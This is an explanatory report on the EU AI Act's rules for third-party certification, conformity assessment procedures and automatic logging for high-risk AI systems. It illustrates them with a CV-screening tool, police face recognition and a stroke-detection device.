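# Third-Party Certification and Real-Time Logging for High-Risk AI Systems

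## What do assurance, certification and logging mean for high-risk AI?

Third-party certification of an AI system is a written statement that the system meets a stated standard, issued by a body independent of both the company that built the system and the organisation that uses it. Real-time logging records a system's operation and sends the records to a monitor within seconds or minutes. A certifier examines the system at a particular moment, usually before anyone relies on it, while logs provide evidence of what the system did afterwards.

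Certification and logging matter most for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or medical treatment, or whom the police identify from a photograph. The main European Union law on such software is the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices and imposes few obligations on most AI systems. Among the systems it permits, those classed as high-risk face the strictest obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk obligations and simplifying some of them.

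Suppose a software vendor sells a CV-screening tool to a large employer that receives 200,000 applications a year, or about 550 a day. The tool scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants, and the employer's recruiters start reading at the top of the list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

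### Assurance, audit, certification and accreditation

Assurance is the broadest of the terms. It means measuring and evaluating a system and communicating the result, so that others can judge whether to trust it. Casovan and Güçlütürk note in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act does not define assurance, and they borrow a definition from the UK government. They also distinguish assurance from compliance. A company complies when it meets the rules that apply to it, while assurance considers more broadly whether the system deserves confidence.

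An electric kettle illustrates the narrower terms. When the manufacturer boils it a few thousand times in its own laboratory and checks the insulation, that is a first-party assessment, because the maker is judging its own product. When a hotel chain that wants 5,000 kettles sends an engineer to test a sample before it orders, that is a second-party assessment, because the chain is the customer. A third-party assessment comes from a laboratory that neither makes the kettle nor intends to buy it. The manufacturer often pays that laboratory, so calling an assessment third-party does not establish that it is impartial.

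If the tests go well, a certification body can certify this model of kettle, which means stating in writing that it meets a named safety standard. In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence, for example from records and interviews, and compares it with criteria fixed beforehand. The hotel's engineer or the factory's own staff could audit the kettle factory, and neither audit has to end in a certificate. Accreditation applies to the laboratory or the certifier, not to the kettle. A national accreditation body examines the organisation and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

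Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product such as a kettle meets the requirements that apply to it, whoever carries it out. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the Act's 2024 text, which defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. The definition doesn't mention an outside assessor. The Act calls outside assessors "conformity assessment bodies", which become "notified bodies" once a member state has designated them to do this work under a given law. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the vendor may do the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control.

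A provider puts the CE marking on a system to indicate that it conforms to the law. An employer who sees the marking on a CV-screening tool cannot tell from it alone whether anyone outside the vendor has examined the tool.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers a specific product, such as one model of kettle. A management-system certificate covers a firm's procedures for designing, testing and correcting what it makes, so a factory can hold one and still ship a faulty kettle. A personal certificate covers an individual, such as a technician who has passed an exam in electrical testing. The vendor of the CV tool could therefore truthfully advertise itself as "certified" on the basis of its procedures, even if no outsider has run a single CV through the tool. A careful employer would ask which version of the tool the certifier tested, if any, and on whose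 CVs.

### Automatic, continuous and real-time

"Logging" is just as ambiguous. Automatic logging means that the system itself records events as it runs, for example that a CV arrived at 09:14 and that version 3.2 of the model gave it a score of 41. Continuous logging means that the system does this throughout its operation, rather than only during a trial period or for one application in a hundred. Neither guarantees when anyone will read the records, so even continuous logs can sit unread on a disk for a year.

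Real-time logging delivers each record to a monitor within seconds or minutes of the event. In real-time monitoring, the monitor, which may be a person or a program, examines the records as they come in and can respond, for instance by pausing the tool.

The difference matters when a tool fails. Suppose an update causes the CV tool to misread any CV laid out in two columns and score it near zero. Automatic, continuous logging captures the evidence from the first hour, but if the vendor reviews its logs once a quarter, the employer may put another 50,000 applications through the faulty tool before anyone looks. Real-time logging alone hardly helps, since the records may only reach a dashboard that nobody watches. With real-time monitoring, an alarm on the share of very low scores might go off within a day, after some 550 applications, but only if someone thought to set up that alarm in advance.

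Some of the AI Act's terms can mislead here. Its definitions use "real-time" for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The term describes how quickly the system makes the match, not how quickly a record of the match reaches anyone. Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to collect and review experience with its systems once they are in use, so that it can correct faults. A provider could do that from monthly reports. For logging, the Act requires that it be automatic.

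### The two routes to high-risk status

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the purpose it serves.

The product route depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on medical devices, lifts, toys and other products. A system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. In 2026 the European Union tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes software meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance. A component still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property. Lawmakers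 also moved machinery into a separate part of Annex I, so machinery law will contain the corresponding AI requirements and most of the AI Act will not apply to machines directly.

Annex III is the route for uses. It covers eight fields:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

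Within each field, the annex lists particular uses, and a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The same ranking software is high-risk if a vendor sells it for sorting job applicants but not if the vendor sells it for sorting recipes. The CV tool is high-risk by this route because Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system within Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four kinds of limited work: performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, and performing a merely preparatory task. Software that converts CVs from one file format to another would presumably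 qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, including their likely performance at work. It is hard to see how a tool could score job applicants without profiling them, so the vendor in the example cannot use the exemption.

Other vendors will try to rely on Article 6(3), and they make the first judgement themselves about whether it applies. As a check, a provider relying on it must write down its reasoning before releasing the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept these duties. The Commission has also released draft guidelines on where the boundaries lie. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, lists the role of human oversight and the treatment of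 interconnected systems among the questions they cover.

An organisation's obligations for a high-risk system depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer. The provider, here the vendor, develops the system or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, uses the system under its own authority. An employer that commissioned a tool and ran it under its own name would be both. The definitions and scope provisions in AGORA's copy also cover a provider outside the Union that sells into it or whose system produces output for use there.

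### When the rules begin, and for whom

The high-risk obligations were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. Neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready in time, and the European Union gave this as its reason for delaying the obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. As of December 2026, the obligations do not yet bind anyone.

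Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market before the relevant rules apply. The 2026 amendment defines "already on the market" generously, by type and model rather than by individual copy. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to fifty more employers in 2029 without additional certification. If the tool's design later changes significantly, the exemption ends and the vendor must comply in full, including the conformity assessment.

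The amendment's explanatory text is unclear about how much a system released before the deadline can change before it loses its exemption. In one sentence the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", and in another only a "significant change" triggers the obligations. Much of software companies' routine work changes a design without clearly changing it significantly. Replacing a hiring tool's underlying language model with a new one looks like a significant change, but retraining the old model on last year's hiring data may or may not count as one. The rule also creates an awkward incentive, because a vendor that releases a mediocre tool before the deadline and leaves its design alone avoids the assessment, while a vendor that redesigns its tool to fix a bias problem may have to undergo it.

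Under the same article, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the employer in the example were a ministry, its old tool would lose its exemption on that date, but a private employer's tool has no such deadline.

### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for a vendor to test a CV tool against. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it requests a standard from one or more of the recognised European standards organisations, reviews what they produce and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

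Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. Following an uncited standard doesn't create the presumption, though the standard may be just as good technically. Providers can also ignore the standards and demonstrate compliance some other way.

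Work on standards for the AI Act has gone slowly. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. It lists one harmonised standard so far, with the rest still in development.

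That standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, and it does carry the presumption. The Parliament's researchers date its publication to October 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced it in July. The standard was cited in October. Digital Policy Alert's entry in a tracker of digital regulation, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, says the standard became applicable on 14 October, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

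EN 18286 sets requirements for how an organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector, defines, runs and maintains its quality procedures. It does not set requirements for the AI systems themselves, so CEN-CENELEC oversells it by saying "This standard changes everything". The vendor of the CV tool can follow it now, and its quality management system will be presumed to comply when the Act's obligations begin. An assessor who wanted to certify the tool itself, by checking how accurately it scores applicants or whether it treats groups of them differently, would not yet have a cited European standard to test it against.

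## When does the EU AI Act require an outside assessor?

The EU AI Act requires an outside assessor mainly for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, and for AI in products that already needed an outside check, such as medical devices. Even in these cases, a provider can sometimes avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For most software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, the provider instead checks its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies, and applies the CE marking.

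The rules are in Article 43, which the EU partly rewrote in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy with a short official summary, still has the old paragraph on products, but its other paragraphs are current.

### Finding the right procedure

A provider whose system is high-risk can find its procedure by answering at most two questions:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, cover the system? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements.
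2. If no product law applies, is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? If so, the provider may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue itself. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

If the answer to both is no, the system falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III and the provider uses internal control. The product question comes first because some systems fit both annexes. For example, Annex III lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which may also be a medical device. The 2026 amendment settled that the product law's procedure applies in these cases.

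Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover every field in the annex except biometrics, and the Act allows only internal control for them. The vendor of a CV-screening tool can pay a certifier to examine it, and some customers may want that, but the certificate would not replace the vendor's own assessment. At present, a certifier could not become a notified body for this work. The amendment added a list of the types of system for which a member state can designate an assessor, with codes for biometrics and for AI in regulated products but none for hiring, credit or education.

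### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their bodily or behavioural traits. A provider that has fully applied the standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if no standards or common specifications exist, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if common specifications exist and it has not applied them. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

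As of December 2026, no provider could meet this condition through standards. The only cited standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system, while the condition concerns the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If the high-risk obligations applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need an outside assessor, unless the Commission had issued common specifications. Outside assessment of biometric systems is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because it is compulsory for now only because the standards are late, and it could become optional before the obligations begin.

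The provider can normally choose any notified body. If the police, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution is going to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. This is the public authority that enforces the Act once systems are on sale. For police and migration uses it must be the national data protection authority or another body with comparable independence, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. (For certain systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any compulsory outside assessment and delegates the work to a notified body.)

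This keeps private certifiers from assessing police face recognition, but it does not guarantee that anyone outside the vendor examines the software. A vendor that has fully applied the standards can still use internal control. The arrangement also means that the same authority may approve a system and later have to investigate it, which gives it some reason to defend its approval. Police software that isn't biometric, such as a tool that estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending, needs no outside assessment under the Act.

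### What each procedure involves

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* describes how a provider assesses its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation, which describes how it built and tested the system, to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation. The procedure does not require new tests, and no one outside the company has to read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

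Assessment by a notified body follows the much longer procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The provider submits one application for its quality management system and another for the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Each must include a written declaration that the provider has not submitted the same application to another notified body, presumably to prevent it from applying to several and choosing the most lenient.

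| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies it | The assessor examines it and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The assessor examines it |
| Training and test data | No outside access | Full access where relevant, within what the task needs |
| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The assessor can demand more, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
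| The trained model | No outside access | Access as a last resort |
| Outcome | The provider's own declaration | A certificate, or a refusal with detailed reasons |
| Later changes | The provider decides whether they need a new assessment | The provider reports them and the assessor decides |
| Later surveillance | No outside audits | Periodic audits, with optional tests |

The assessor can get access to the data far more easily than to the model. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. Trade secrets law still applies. If the documents and the provider's test results satisfy the assessor, it can issue a certificate, officially called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", without running the system.

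If the notified body refuses a certificate because the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, which can be expensive. For providers that pass, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. It may also enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it may test the certified systems again. Annex VII doesn't set how often the audits take place, so a notified body that wants to please its customers could audit them infrequently.

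### Expiry and reassessment

Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for an Annex I system. The notified body can extend it by up to the same period each time, after reassessing the system. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline.

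An assessment done through internal control has no expiry date because it produces no certificate. A vendor that assessed its CV tool in December 2027 could still rely on that assessment in 2035, as long as it kept up its monitoring duties and did not substantially modify the tool.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment under either procedure, even if the provider no longer sells it and only an existing customer still uses it. Under the definition in AGORA's copy of the Act, a change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For example, if the vendor starts selling its CV tool for deciding promotions as well, the tool has a new purpose and the vendor must assess it again.

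The rule is different for systems that keep learning after release. If the vendor retrains its tool every month on recent hiring decisions, and described this retraining and its effects in the original documentation, the monthly changes don't count as substantial modifications. The thirtieth version could rank applicants quite differently from the first without needing a new assessment, as long as the differences stayed within what the vendor had described. This gives the vendor a reason to describe future changes broadly. Under Annex VII, a notified body can object to a vague description, but under internal control the vendor alone judges whether the description was specific enough. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list of planned guidance on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange documents.

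### AI in regulated products

Each product law in Annex I has its own set of assessment procedures. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures for each product category, from toys to cableways, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but readers can check their mapping against the laws.

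Most of the laws draw on a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer does everything itself. Under module B, an outside body examines the product's design. The manufacturer can combine this with module C, under which it ensures itself that production matches the approved design. Under module H, an outside body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, and variant H1 adds a design examination. The AI Act's Annex VII closely resembles H1, but Jacobs and colleagues found that H1 is available only for lifts and cableways. Several other procedures, including B with C, involve no audit of the quality system.

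A cycling helmet that inflates an airbag when its software detects a fall would probably belong to the middle category of protective equipment, for which the procedure is B with C. Under the 2024 text, an outside assessor would have examined the design, including the software, but not how the manufacturer tests updates or responds to reports of airbags that failed to open. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that an assessor also needs to know how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. Their argument seems right for software that changes every month. It is less compelling for a model that the manufacturer trains once and never alters, although even a fixed model can perform worse when the conditions around it change.

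Under the 2026 version of Article 43(3), the provider still follows the product law's procedure, but the assessment must now include the provider's quality management system under Article 17. Annex VII's rules on approving and periodically auditing that system also apply. To limit duplication, a provider that already runs a quality system under its product law can build the AI procedures into it.

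Lawmakers also avoided a gap that the Commission's original proposal would have opened. The proposal added the quality-system assessment but deleted the provisions giving assessors access to data, tests and the model. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, where a product law relied on module H, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without examining the AI system. The final text keeps the access provisions. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, nine days after the EU signed the amendment, but it discusses only the proposal, so its criticism on this point does not apply to current law.

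#### Self-assessment through standards

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The amendment preserves this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Manufacturers can't use this option yet because the standards for those requirements don't exist. Once they do, some toys and boats could contain high-risk AI that no notified body has examined.

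This also bears on a dispute about classification. A system counts as high-risk by the product route only if the product law requires third-party assessment, and the dispute is over whether a law "requires" assessment that the manufacturer can avoid by following standards. On a strict reading it does not, and the high-risk rules would not cover the AI in such products. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because the AI Act's conditions for self-assessment would then have nothing to apply to. The amendment's explanatory text supports them, since it refers to manufacturers using the standards option for products that contain high-risk AI.

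The new wording is less clear about who checks the quality system when a manufacturer takes this option. The provisions on quality systems that now apply assume a notified body is involved, but under the same paragraph, high-risk AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use one. The wording most likely means that the manufacturer checks its own quality system, which would leave the gap open for anyone who follows the standards.

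#### Machinery

Because machinery now has separate rules, the new Article 43(3) doesn't apply to machines. The Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. That regulation already requires an outside assessor for safety functions that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves, so a robot that learns where people tend to stand and slows down near them will still need one. But the manufacturer can choose modules B and C, which don't include a quality-system audit. The Commission must carry over the duty to have a quality management system, but it doesn't have to carry over the Article 43 rule that an assessor must examine that system. Unless it adds that rule anyway, the gap in quality-system checks that lawmakers closed for helmets may remain for robots.

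#### Risks the product laws do not count

Jacobs and colleagues object more fundamentally to how the AI Act classifies AI in products as high-risk. The Act relies on product laws to determine which goods are dangerous enough to need outside assessment, and legislators mostly made that decision before anyone expected such goods to contain AI. If a manufacturer adds an AI safety component to a product that never needed outside assessment, the component is not high-risk, however much danger it adds. None of the requirements for high-risk systems then apply to it, including those on data and human oversight.

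Custom-made medical devices are the most striking example Jacobs and colleagues give. Medical device law sorts devices by risk into classes I to III. Class III devices normally need assessment by a notified body, but custom-made ones need it only if they are implants. Software made for one patient could therefore guide life-or-death decisions about that patient and still not be high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues call this a legislative failure that needs urgent correction, and they think lawmakers probably did not intend it. Medical device law has other safeguards for custom-made devices, but those don't include the AI Act's requirements.

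The amendment leaves both problems in place. If anything, it narrows the product route, since a product that needs outside assessment only because of, say, radio interference no longer qualifies. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws already protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's requirements can be reduced. The Commission may reduce the quality-system requirements, so part of what the amendment added could stop applying to some products.

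### Three cases

The vendor of the CV-screening tool has the simplest path. No product law covers the tool and it doesn't use biometrics, so internal control applies. The vendor has a cited standard only for its quality management system, so it must decide for itself how accurately the tool has to rank job applicants and document why the tool meets that level. It must also sign the declaration. If the vendor added a feature that infers emotions from video interviews, the tool would become a biometric system, but the vendor could not sell that feature for hiring because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

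Software that detectives use to compare faces from recorded camera footage with a database of suspects counts as remote biometric identification. Without a full set of standards, the vendor must go to the market surveillance authority, which examines its quality system and documentation. If the vendor sells the same software to a football club to spot banned fans, it can take that version to any notified body. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches the photo in her own passport falls outside point 1, because it confirms an identity she has already claimed.

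If the vendor builds the software into a wireless camera, the camera falls under radio equipment law, which is in Section A of Annex I and lets manufacturers assess their own compliance with some requirements. Read literally, the new rule for systems that fit both annexes might put the whole camera under that weaker procedure. Lawmakers probably didn't want this, and an authority could answer that radio law covers the camera and not the identification software, but the text would be better if it said so.

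The third system reads brain scans for signs of a stroke. Because a wrong reading could kill the patient, the system belongs in class III, and medical device law requires a notified body regardless of the AI Act. The manufacturer can choose an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation, or an examination of a representative device combined with checks on production. Either way, the notified body must now also check the system against the AI Act's requirements and examine the quality system. The hospital buying this software will therefore have better evidence of an outside check than the employer buying the CV tool, although both products carry the same CE marking.

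### Should hiring and credit systems need an outside assessor?

The main argument for requiring an outside assessor is the provider's conflict of interest. If the vendor of a hiring tool finds a serious fault during internal control, it has to delay its own product, and if it overlooks the fault, the applicants whom the tool wrongly ranks low will probably never find out. Internal control also includes no outside surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the provider assesses its quality system only once, whereas a notified body returns to check that the provider still follows it. Under the 2026 amendment, an airbag helmet now needs an audit of its maker's quality system, while a tool that ranks 200,000 job applicants a year does not.

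The European Commission's *Recital 125*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the lawmakers' reason for the difference. They accepted that outside assessment is important for complex and risky systems. But they limited compulsory outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and systems outside products pose different kinds of risk. This worry is reasonable, since a laboratory that can tell whether a boiler leaks gas may be unable to tell whether a ranking of job applicants is discriminatory, and its certificate might reassure employers without protecting anyone.

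Another objection is that if every hiring, credit and education system needed a certificate, a shortage of assessors could keep good systems off the market for months. Outside assessors also have conflicts of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the Act's reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. Finally, an assessor who sees a hiring tool before its release cannot know how employers will use it. A small error in the ranking matters far more if recruiters read only the top fifty CVs than if they read all of them.

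These objections are stronger against introducing compulsory assessment immediately than against ever introducing it. Training and practice could cure the certifiers' inexperience. The objection from missing standards is weaker still, because the Act requires the provider of a biometric system to use an outside assessor when standards are missing, but leaves the vendor of a hiring tool to interpret the vague requirements alone. The argument that biometric identification is more intrusive supports treating the two systems differently in general, but it doesn't explain why a hiring tool vendor needs less supervision when the rules are unclear.

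Evidence on how many faults providers miss, and how many of those an outside assessor would find, would settle the matter. Nobody has that evidence for internal control under the AI Act, because the obligations have not begun. Article 43(6) lets the Commission later extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to systems under points 2 to 8 without a new law, though the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change. In deciding, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

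The capacity condition could delay any extension indefinitely. Assessors have little reason to hire experts in employment discrimination while no law requires outside assessment of hiring tools, and the Commission has reason to wait until they have those experts. Since the power covers parts of Annex VII, the Commission could start with audits of quality management systems, for which assessors already have a cited standard, EN 18286. These audits would catch a vendor that ignores complaints or releases untested updates, but someone would still have to test the tool to establish whether it ranks applicants fairly.

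## What does the EU AI Act require to be logged?

The EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically. For most systems, the provider decides which events to record. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Nobody has to send the logs to a regulator, a certifier or a customer while the system is running.

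The main duties are in Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. The July 2026 amendment postponed them along with the other high-risk obligations but did not change their wording.

### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 first requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The system itself has to do the recording, so a recruiter who copies the CV tool's scores into a spreadsheet would not satisfy the rule. A tool that stopped logging after a three-month pilot would also fail, because the system must be able to log throughout its lifetime. This requirement does not set how long anyone must keep the logs.

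Read literally, Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events but does not require anyone to keep logging turned on. Other articles mostly close this gap. Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to explain, where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions. An employer that turned logging off against the instructions would therefore break the law. If the instructions didn't mention logging, the employer could argue that it had no logs to keep, though an authority would probably answer that a duty to keep logs implies a duty to create them.

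Article 12(2) limits the required events to those relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

For the CV tool, a sudden rise in near-zero scores would be relevant to risk, and a change of model version could be relevant to substantial modification. But these are guesses about what the vendor should log, because the Act lists no events for hiring tools. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide for developers, also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Among other things, it suggests recording the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and checking for drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance.

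The logs must make the system traceable to a level "appropriate to the intended purpose", and under internal control the vendor judges what is appropriate. One vendor might record every CV it receives, with the score and the model version. Another might record only errors and the average score for each day. If an update made the tool misread two-column CVs, the daily averages might show that something had gone wrong, but not which applicants were affected, so the employer could not reconsider them. The second vendor's logs hardly seem appropriate for a hiring tool, but Article 12 does not clearly rule them out.

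### The minimum list for remote biometric identification

Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list of contents. Under Article 12(3), as AGORA's copy of the Act gives it, the logs must include at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

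The last item depends on Article 14(5), which allows a deployer to act on an identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

If the police arrest the wrong person, an investigator can use the records on this list to find out which image produced the match and who confirmed it. The list is less useful for investigating a missed match, because the system doesn't have to record the input when a search finds no match. It also omits the software version, the similarity score and the threshold above which the system reports a match. A vendor may still need to record these under the general purposes in Article 12(2), since without them it would be difficult to tell whether a run of false matches came from poor images or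 a lowered threshold.

Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation have no minimum list, even though they belong to the same point of Annex III.

Police forces that search recorded footage have additional duties that do not depend on the automatic logs. Under Article 26(10), they must document each use in the relevant police file and show these records to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request, leaving out sensitive operational data. They must also send both authorities an annual report, which can combine several deployments. This is one of the few places where the Act requires a deployer to report on its use of a system without being asked.

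### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers. The Act does not define control. If the vendor runs the CV tool on its own servers and recruiters use it through a browser, the vendor presumably controls the logs. If the employer installs the tool on its own servers, the employer controls them and the vendor may not have any. Neither article requires either party to give the other a copy.

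The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act mentions data protection law in particular, so this exception could shorten the period as well as lengthen it. Six months is short for a hiring tool, because an applicant rejected in January may not learn until the autumn that the tool also ranked similar applicants low. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the record of her application.

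Some writers say logs must be kept for ten years, apparently because they confuse Article 19 with Article 18. Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents for ten years after releasing the system. These are the technical documentation, the quality management documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity, but not the logs. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to assembling compliance records, gives a minimum of six months for logs but ten years for "high-risk classifications". This can't be right, since Articles 12 and 19 apply only to high-risk systems. An employer that followed the guide would keep data about job applicants for twenty times the minimum period, and could have trouble justifying that under data protection law.

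#### Banks and insurers

Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. This applies whether a bank builds its own credit-scoring system or buys one. The Act sets no separate retention period for these logs, so a bank would probably apply the same schedule as for its other records.

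The special rule for financial institutions depends on who keeps the logs, not on what the system does. A software company that sells credit-scoring tools to banks but is not itself a financial institution must follow the ordinary six-month rule for any logs it controls.

### Monitoring by deployers and access for authorities

Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor how the system is working "on the basis of the instructions for use". The Act doesn't set how often they must do this. Since the vendor writes the instructions, it largely determines how closely deployers monitor the system, and it may prefer instructions that customers find undemanding. A bank meets this duty by complying with the internal governance rules for its sector.

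If the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, the reporting rules for providers apply to the employer instead.

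Authorities can see the logs only on request. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who has to provide the same access. Article 21 does not mention deployers, such as an employer that keeps the logs on its own servers. They have a vaguer duty to cooperate with authorities under Article 26(12), and the authority can also use its general powers under market surveillance law.

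The 2026 amendment improved access in two ways. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could previously request "documentation" created under the Act. They can now request "any information or documentation" through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. Logs fit more easily under the new wording. The amendment also lets the AI Office order companies it supervises to keep all the data it needs to assess compliance. This matters because an investigation can easily take longer than six months. But the AI Office supervises only some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 21 does not give national authorities the power to stop a provider from deleting logs, so they would need to find that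 power in other laws.

### Automatic but not real-time

The Act requires automatic recording but not real-time transmission. A CV tool that wrote its logs to a disk on the vendor's premises could satisfy Article 12, as long as it recorded the required events and the vendor could produce the logs on request. No article sets a maximum delay between an event and when a person or a monitoring program can read about it.

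The best case for an implicit real-time requirement rests on Article 14, which covers human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, detect anomalies and stop it. A surgeon deciding whether to stop a surgical robot needs information immediately, so the system must in effect provide it in real time. But the provider can do that with a display on the surgeon's screen, and no record has to leave the operating theatre. Article 14 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Errors in a hiring tool usually do their damage over days or weeks, so a vendor could plausibly argue that a weekly report is enough.

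The Act doesn't require tamper-evident logs either, although techniques exist to make changes to logs detectable. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 protect a system against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, so they don't cover a provider that deletes embarrassing entries from its own logs. The provider would breach its duty to keep the logs, and it could be fined if it gave an authority misleading information, but the authority would first have to notice the deletion.

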